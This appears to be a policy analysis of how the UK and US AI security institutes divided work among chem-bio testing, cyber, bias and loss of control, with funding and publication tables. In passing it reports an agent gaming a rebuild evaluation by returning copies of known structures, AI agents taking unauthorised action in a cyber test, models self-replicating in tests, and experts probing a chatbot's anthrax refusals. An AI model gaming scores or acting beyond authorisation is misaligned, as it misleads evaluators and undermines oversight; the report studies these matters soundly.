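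Muthupandiyan and colleagues had four coding agents, AI models that write and run software on their own, try to rebuild selected functions of three scientific tools. Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor, the training data and either the abstract or the full text of the original paper, but no internet access. The researchers gave every agent three attempts and scored each rebuilt tool as a percentage of the original's performance.

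| Original tool | Average score with the full paper | Average cost of an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A private tool for designing molecules | 99–101% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | 77–110% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures | No clear success | $31.24 |

The third tool was the most complex. One agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, appeared to match it, but inspection showed that the agent had mostly returned copies of known structures instead of building a tool that could generate new ones. Claude Opus 5 reached 60% on its best attempt, but its designs were far less varied than the original tool's.

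The agents were working towards one measure that the tool's creators had not tried to maximise, so a score above 100% does not mean that an agent had improved on the original. The agents may also have remembered parts of the two public tools from their own training. Memory is less likely to explain the results for the private tool, whose code was never released, but that tool was also the simplest of the three. Someone rebuilding a tool in real life would also have to collect the training data first.

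Still, a few dollars and half a day were enough to reproduce useful functions of two published tools. A developer who withholds a model for safety reasons but describes it fully in a paper may reveal more than intended. Yet leaving out details would make it harder for other researchers to check the results.

### The American agreements of 2026

The US institute gained better access to models in 2026, but its published results did not improve. In May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover models before and after release. These agreements suit chemical and biological testing well because developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards and testing can take place in classified settings.

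NIST published no score for chemistry or biology alongside the agreements, so the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 still appear to be the clearest public example of the US institute's results in biology. Those tests are almost two years old. Developers can choose whether to include the institute's findings in a system card, the document that describes a model's testing at launch, and OpenAI did not include them for o1.

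The UK institute made similar arrangements, expanding its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announcing one with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the same day as NIST's announcement. AISI said the Microsoft partnership covers tests of high-risk abilities and safeguards, and research on the resilience of society.

In July 2026 the two institutes published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. The assessment partly broke the US institute's silence about particular models, but it dealt with cyber security.

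### Why most of the published tests concern cyber security

The UK institute had published about 40 posts in 2026 by 25 November. Ten had "cyber" in the title, and two were labelled "Chem-Bio". Seven of the ten reported how well models could carry out cyber attacks, including separate evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI's website lists no corresponding posts about either model's abilities in biology. Both chem-bio posts appeared on 26 October and summarised the papers on protein models and rebuilt tools.

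The posts from 2025 suggest that chemistry and biology did not lose ground to cyber security. The institute had never published much about biology, and no title that year mentioned any of the three subjects. The number of titles then rose from zero to ten for cyber security and from zero to two for chemistry and biology.

The institute has not explained this imbalance, so the reasons given here are plausible inferences. Organisations that defend computer networks can use a public warning straight away, and in 2026 the institute worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on advice for them. Most readers cannot act on a warning about biology, and it might help those who want to cause harm. Events may also have played a part, since one of the ten cyber titles is an incident report about AI agents that took unauthorised action during one of the institute's tests.

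The silence is only weak evidence that the work shrank. For most of 2025 the institute posted nothing specifically about chem-bio testing, but the *Frontier AI Trends Report* later revealed that it had been testing models all along, including with the new image-based tasks. Something similar could be true of 2026. The two October papers list 12 different authors from the institute, and it was advertising that summer for another specialist for the team.

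The October papers may give a misleading picture of that team's work. Both concern safeguards for specialised models, and publishing such research helps developers while revealing little about what any chatbot can do. Tests of whether the newest general-purpose models could help a novice or an expert are more sensitive, and their results are missing from the public record.

None of this rules out a smaller share for chemistry and biology. The institute has not published its spending or staff by subject, and a growing cyber programme could have taken money or computing power that would otherwise have gone to the chem-bio team. The institute has also been slow to follow up its plans. In December 2025 it intended to publish regular editions of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* and hoped to release more from its laboratory studies. Eleven months later, its list of posts included neither a second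 edition nor anything on those studies.

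## Whether the focus displaced work on other risks

When the British government renamed its institute in February 2025, several organisations objected for different reasons. Full Fact and the Ada Lovelace Institute feared that it would neglect bias and misinformation, while the Center for AI Policy feared that it would neglect loss of control. The AI Now Institute warned of a turn towards defence. Biosecurity specialists separately complain that governments test chatbots and largely ignore biological AI models.

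### Bias, discrimination and misinformation

Full Fact, a fact-checking charity in London, made the broadest complaint. Andrew Dudfield, its head of AI, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations in AI development", UKTN reported. He argued that security and transparency support each other. If ministers stopped asking what data companies used to train their models, he said, the most powerful internet platforms would make those decisions out of public view.

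Michael Birtwistle is an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society. The Independent reported that he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI safety institute's scope, and that he said it was unclear whether anyone else had a plan to deal with it.

Both men could cite earlier promises. Sunak had said the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. In the founding paper, the UK government had said its tests of societal impacts would build on work by the Ada Lovelace Institute, among others.

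A spokesperson for the science department told UKTN that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute", and that the government was helping regulators keep pace with AI. Kyle (2025) likewise pointed to his department's other schemes.

This reply works well when an organisation uses AI to make decisions about people. The Equality Act 2010 forbids employers and service providers to discriminate, whether or not they use software, and a regulator can investigate the organisation responsible. Birtwistle cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. The Dutch case was presumably the childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authority used a risk-scoring system and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. An institute that tests frontier models would not have examined that system.

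The reply is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot. In the institute's own 2024 experiment, a model gave teenagers different career advice depending on how affluent their parents were. No employer or lender was involved, and the Equality Act does not cover discrimination by social class, so a regulator might have no basis for acting.

The government can also argue that only the state can test for weapons risks, whereas universities and charities can test for bias. The career experiment needed little more than invented profiles and access to a model. This is a good reason to spend most of the institute's money on subjects that outsiders cannot handle, but not to rule out bias testing altogether, because it is cheap and outsiders lack the institute's early access to models.

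UK AISI continued its work on misinformation, unlike its work on bias, and now calls the subject "human influence". In September 2025 it published a study of people who use chatbots to find political information, and in December *Science* published its research on how AI models persuade, according to the institute. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that people increasingly use AI to research political issues and that models are becoming more persuasive.

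The founding paper had suggested tools to search training data for bias. The institute did go on to study training data, the subject Dudfield raised, but for other reasons. It has published work on removing dangerous biology from the data and on how attackers could tamper with it.

### Loss of control

The Center for AI Policy published *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) on the day of the renaming. The Center said that "security" usually implies an attacker, while "safety" also covers things that fail by themselves. It expected the institute to now study only harms with a clear perpetrator, and compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. Its examples of what might go wrong included AI malfunctions in water management, electricity grids and financial markets.

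This was a fair reading of the February announcement, which gave only examples of misuse, but it fit the institute's later plans less well. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle wrote that the country could not safely ignore risks from the models themselves. The AI Security Institute's research agenda of May 2025 included autonomous systems among its six areas of risk. Under societal resilience, the institute planned to study AI embedded in critical national infrastructure and markets destabilised by interacting AI agents. These topics cover most of the Center's examples.

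UK AISI also built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet, and later reported scores on some simplified ones. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these, but by summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The institute had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves without instructions.

The subject drew more attention in 2026, when AI agents took unauthorised action during one of the institute's cyber tests. The institute published an investigation into why the model did this. In October the government set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

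The Center's warning has not held up as a claim that the institute abandoned work on loss of control after the renaming. Someone who thinks losing control of AI is the greatest danger could still say the institute does too little of this work. But that is a judgement about how much attention the subject deserves, and it could be right even if chem-bio testing had never existed.

### Biological AI models

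Hopkins makes the best case for more work on biological models in her commentary on the American AI Action Plan. The leading AI companies already run many complex and costly biosecurity tests on their own chatbots, so another government test of a chatbot may add less than a first test of a powerful biological model. The biological model Evo 2 did receive a safety evaluation, but it came from Jassi Pannu, a colleague of Hopkins at Johns Hopkins.

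Hopkins wanted the US institute to choose a few biological models based on factors such as their training data, how general they are and how well they work with other models. It would then offer to help the developers with testing. Her argument applies equally to Britain's institute.

The record supports her concern. In February 2024 UK AISI said that the advanced systems it studied included "highly capable narrow AI models that could cause harm in specific domains". But it did not publish its first two blog posts about biological models until October 2026. The US institute asked for advice on such models in 2024 and does not appear to have published a test of one since.

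There are reasonable arguments for starting with chatbots. Far more people use them, and a novice can ask a chatbot for help without knowing how to run scientific software. Chatbots can also now operate biological models, which, as Hopkins acknowledges, is making the two harder to separate. So when the UK institute tests a chatbot equipped with biological design software, it learns something about both.

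Testing chatbots for chemical and biological risks more plausibly competes for staff with work on biological models than with work on bias, because a virologist who spends a month writing questions for chatbots can't use that time to examine a protein model. Neither institute has published figures showing how its specialists divide their time. If chatbot tests did crowd out work on biological models, the obvious remedy would be a larger chem-bio team, whereas critics worried about bias would want the opposite.

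### A turn towards defence

Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at AI Now, saw the institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards using frontier AI in defence. She argued that frontier models have security weaknesses and that an adversary could extract sensitive training data from them. She also argued that superficial tests "under the banner of security" might lead to models being approved before they were ready. She wanted evaluations to be independent of partnerships with industry.

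Khlaaf was worried about the institute helping the armed forces decide whether a model is fit for military use. Kyle's letter described only a different kind of collaboration, in which defence scientists help the institute judge whether a civilian chatbot is dangerous.

Official ties have grown since then. In a parliamentary answer of March 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan described a plan to develop AI-enabled defence and security capabilities. He said in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the institute's work complemented this plan, which suggests that the two are connected but separate. Another minister said in July that the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. That would move it closer to the centre of government but not into the Ministry of Defence.

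None of the institute's blog posts describes testing a model for military use. Such work might well be secret, so its absence from the posts does not prove Khlaaf wrong. The published evidence shows closer ties to the security services but no change in the tests' purpose.

Her point about industry is stronger. The institute depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models, and some of them also pay for research it organises. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among the backers of the Alignment Project, the institute's main fund for research on keeping AI systems under control (*The Alignment Project by UK AISI*). The institute also tests Anthropic's models. There is no evidence that these ties have softened its findings, but they are a reason to want outside reviewers for all its tests, including those on chemistry and biology.

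### The institute's stated priorities

The institute's own documents show which subjects gained and lost a place between 2023 and 2025.

| Subject | November 2023 | February 2024 | 2025 research agenda | December 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | Example of misuse | One of two misuse workstreams | Main area, details withheld | Results |
| Cyber attacks | Example of misuse | One of two misuse workstreams | Main area | Results |
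| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not listed | Not listed | Part of criminal misuse, or under exploration | Not a listed subject |
| Loss of control | Main area | Main area | Main area | Results |
| Safeguards | Main area | Main area | Separate team | Results |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Under misuse and societal impacts | Part of other areas | Main area | Results |
| Wider effects on society | Main area | Main area | Main area | Results |
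| Bias and discrimination | Part of societal impacts | Not listed, but one study reported | Not listed | Not a listed subject |

Of the founding paper's subjects in this table, only bias later disappeared, and it had faded before ministers excluded it. In October 2024, four months before it was renamed, the AI Security Institute gave two examples of psychological risk under societal impacts: whether models can manipulate people's beliefs, and whether their advice is safe. That description did not mention bias.

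The spokesperson's claim that bias had "never been" a priority is therefore nearly right about the institute's practice, but it does not fit the founding paper or Sunak's promise. Ministers had begun narrowing the subject earlier. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* limited the 2023 summit's main agenda to misuse and loss of control, and said that other forums, including the OECD and the Council of Europe, were already working on other harms.

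### Money and staff

The science department planned to give the institute £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, according to DSIT (2025). The £60 million a year was meant to maintain current operations. Mint's *AI oversight*, a newspaper column of September 2026, mentions £240 million from the government as well as the annual budget, but the £240 million is the total for those four years, not extra money.

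In October 2026 the government added £120 million, equal to two years of the planned budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for testing, research and technical standards, but does not say how many years it will cover. None of these figures is broken down by subject, so they cannot show whether chem-bio testing received a growing share of the money.

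The institute's grants are easier to compare:

| Fund | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Keeping AI systems under human control | £27 million from all backers, for a first group of 60 projects |
| Challenge Fund | AI misuse and failures of critical systems | £5 million |
| Systemic safety grants | Making society more resilient to AI | At most £4 million, for 20 awards |

The £4 million is a maximum, since each award could be worth up to £200,000. The Challenge Fund has the same limit per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The institute's list of posts does not mention a comparable fund for chemistry and biology. Loss of control has received far more grant money than any other subject, though some of that money comes from outside the institute. Much of the spending on chem-bio testing probably goes on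 staff and laboratory contracts, which a comparison of grants would leave out.

Other parts of government received money for some of the same subjects in October 2026. The Treasury announced £165 million for biosecurity, most of it for the new AI Biosecurity Lab, and £23 million over three years for an institute that studies AI's economic effects. The Treasury listed no funding specifically for bias, and the closest item was a £60 million procurement scheme that covers AI assurance and several other subjects.

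Staff figures also do not show whether the focus displaced other work, because the institute has not published the number of people in each team. AISI said it had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of that year. It had more than 30 by May.

One early sign suggests that security subjects came first. AISI's *Fourth progress report* records that in April 2024 the institute tested public models for cyber, chemical and biological abilities, autonomy and the strength of their safeguards. The tests did not cover societal impacts, although the societal impacts team had had a research director since February. The team may have been too new, or its studies with human volunteers may not have suited this kind of exercise.

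### Published work by subject

The institute's blog gives a rough measure of its public output. These counts sort each post by its main subject, judging from its title and summary:

| Main subject | 2025 | 2026, to November |
|---|---|---|
| Control and behaviour of AI systems | 7 | 11 |
| Cyber attack and defence | 0 | 8 |
| Safeguards and model security | 6 | 1 |
| People and society | 4 | 5 |
| Crime | 2 | 1 |
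| Chemistry and biology | 0 | 2 |
| Methods, partnerships and general news | 14 | 13 |

Two of the ten posts from 2026 with "cyber" in the title are listed here under other headings, because one is about fraud and the other is about agents that broke their instructions. Several other posts could reasonably go under a different heading.

The institute has published the fewest posts on chemistry and biology and the most on the control of AI systems. One would expect the opposite if weapons testing had crowded out everything else, but the institute keeps most of its chem-bio work secret, so posts are a very poor guide to how much of it there is. They are a better guide to less secret work. Work on people and society continued at about the same rate after the renaming, and included studies of chatbots that flatter their users and of how AI affects productivity at work.

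By contrast, none of the nearly 100 posts on the list, which goes back to February 2024, mentions bias or discrimination in its title or summary. The career study is in the body of one of the oldest posts.

### What would show displacement

Chem-bio testing displaced other work only if it caused that work to shrink. For example, an institute might have twenty people working on chem-bio testing and five on bias. If ministers rule out bias work and the five move to a new crime team, chem-bio testing did not cause the bias work to end. If managers instead move the five to help the chem-bio team test a powerful new model, chem-bio testing has displaced the bias work. In both cases, an outsider would see chem-bio testing continue and bias work stop.

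A reader could distinguish the two using internal records, most usefully the number of staff in each team before and after the change, the computing time each team used, and the reasons managers gave for cancelling or refusing projects. A direct admission would also help, such as a statement that the institute had postponed a study because it needed the staff for biological tests. Neither institute has published anything of this kind.

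The public record offers only indirect evidence, but it suggests that a political choice displaced work on bias. A shortage of money or staff would probably have reduced work on several of the smaller subjects at once. Instead, ministers excluded only bias by name while creating a criminal misuse team, and three months later the institute described societal resilience as a "new research activity for 2025". An institute that could start two new lines of work could presumably have afforded another inexpensive study of bias.

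Bias research and chem-bio testing also need different staff. The first needs social scientists and programmers, while the second needs virologists and chemists, so ending one does not free many people for the other. Persuasion research, on which the same team had decided to concentrate, was probably the closest competitor for the bias researchers' time.

Testing may still have displaced some work on other risks in 2024, because the institute was small, models were arriving quickly, and managers had limited time for anything outside the main tests. If so, the pressure came from security testing as a whole rather than from chemistry and biology specifically. Ministers then decided to leave that work out permanently.

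Displacement is less likely while an institute's budget is growing, because it can add biologists without losing other staff, as the UK institute could in its first two years. Once the budget stops growing, more work on one subject usually means less on another. The planned fall in the UK institute's budget from £66 million to £60 million made such trade-offs more likely from April 2026, at least until the extra £120 million arrives.

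### The American record

It is more plausible that chemical and biological testing competed with other work for resources at the US institute, which has much less money. Its June 2025 mandate added tests of foreign AI systems and work on international standards without a matching increase in funds. The institute has not published a breakdown of its evaluations, staff or spending by subject.

There too, however, political choice explains the loss of bias work better than the focus on chemical and biological risks does. Biden's memorandum had allowed for tests of discrimination "as appropriate", but Lutnick's mandate left them out. The Trump administration objected to the subject itself, and in its AI Action Plan it told NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk management framework. There is also little sign that the institute had done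 much bias testing before then, since the joint tests it published in 2024 dealt with models' capabilities and safeguards.

The Center for AI Policy's warning about loss of control fits the United States better than Britain. The Center had urged the US institute to keep working on technical risks within AI systems as well as misuse, but the new mandate omitted system autonomy. Nothing suggests that chemistry and biology replaced it, since they were already listed alongside it. By October 2026 the institute's parent agency was issuing safety guidance that the press discussed in connection with rogue AI agents, so the subject had partly returned.

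If any work was displaced at the US institute, it may have been chem-bio testing. Since its renaming, the institute has published assessments of Chinese models, including a cyber-only assessment of Kimi K3, while its first chemistry benchmark with Scale AI was slow to appear. Either a small staff with too many duties or a decision to keep biological results secret could explain this pattern.

### Whether cyber security has drawn effort from chemistry and biology

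The UK institute's rush of cyber publications in 2026 raises the same question about Britain. There was certainly political pressure. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the October funding to growing concern about cyber attacks, after AI models had found critical flaws in a widely used programming language. Professional Security puts the Budget's investment in cyber defences at £154 million.

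Biological testing continued through this period. In May 2026, The Star described the institute's experts trying to get past a chatbot's refusals on anthrax. The article appeared between two of the institute's reports on the cyber abilities of new models. In October, the government also gave slightly more new money to biosecurity than to cyber defence, although almost none of the biosecurity money was for testing AI models.

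If cyber work has taken resources from the chem-bio team, they are more likely to be computing power and engineers than biologists. Long cyber tests need a lot of computing power, whereas a set of written biology questions needs little. In the autumn, the institute's engineers had to rebuild the security of its testing systems, which could have delayed every team that uses them. The AI Biosecurity Lab may compete for the biologists, because it will need people with similar training.
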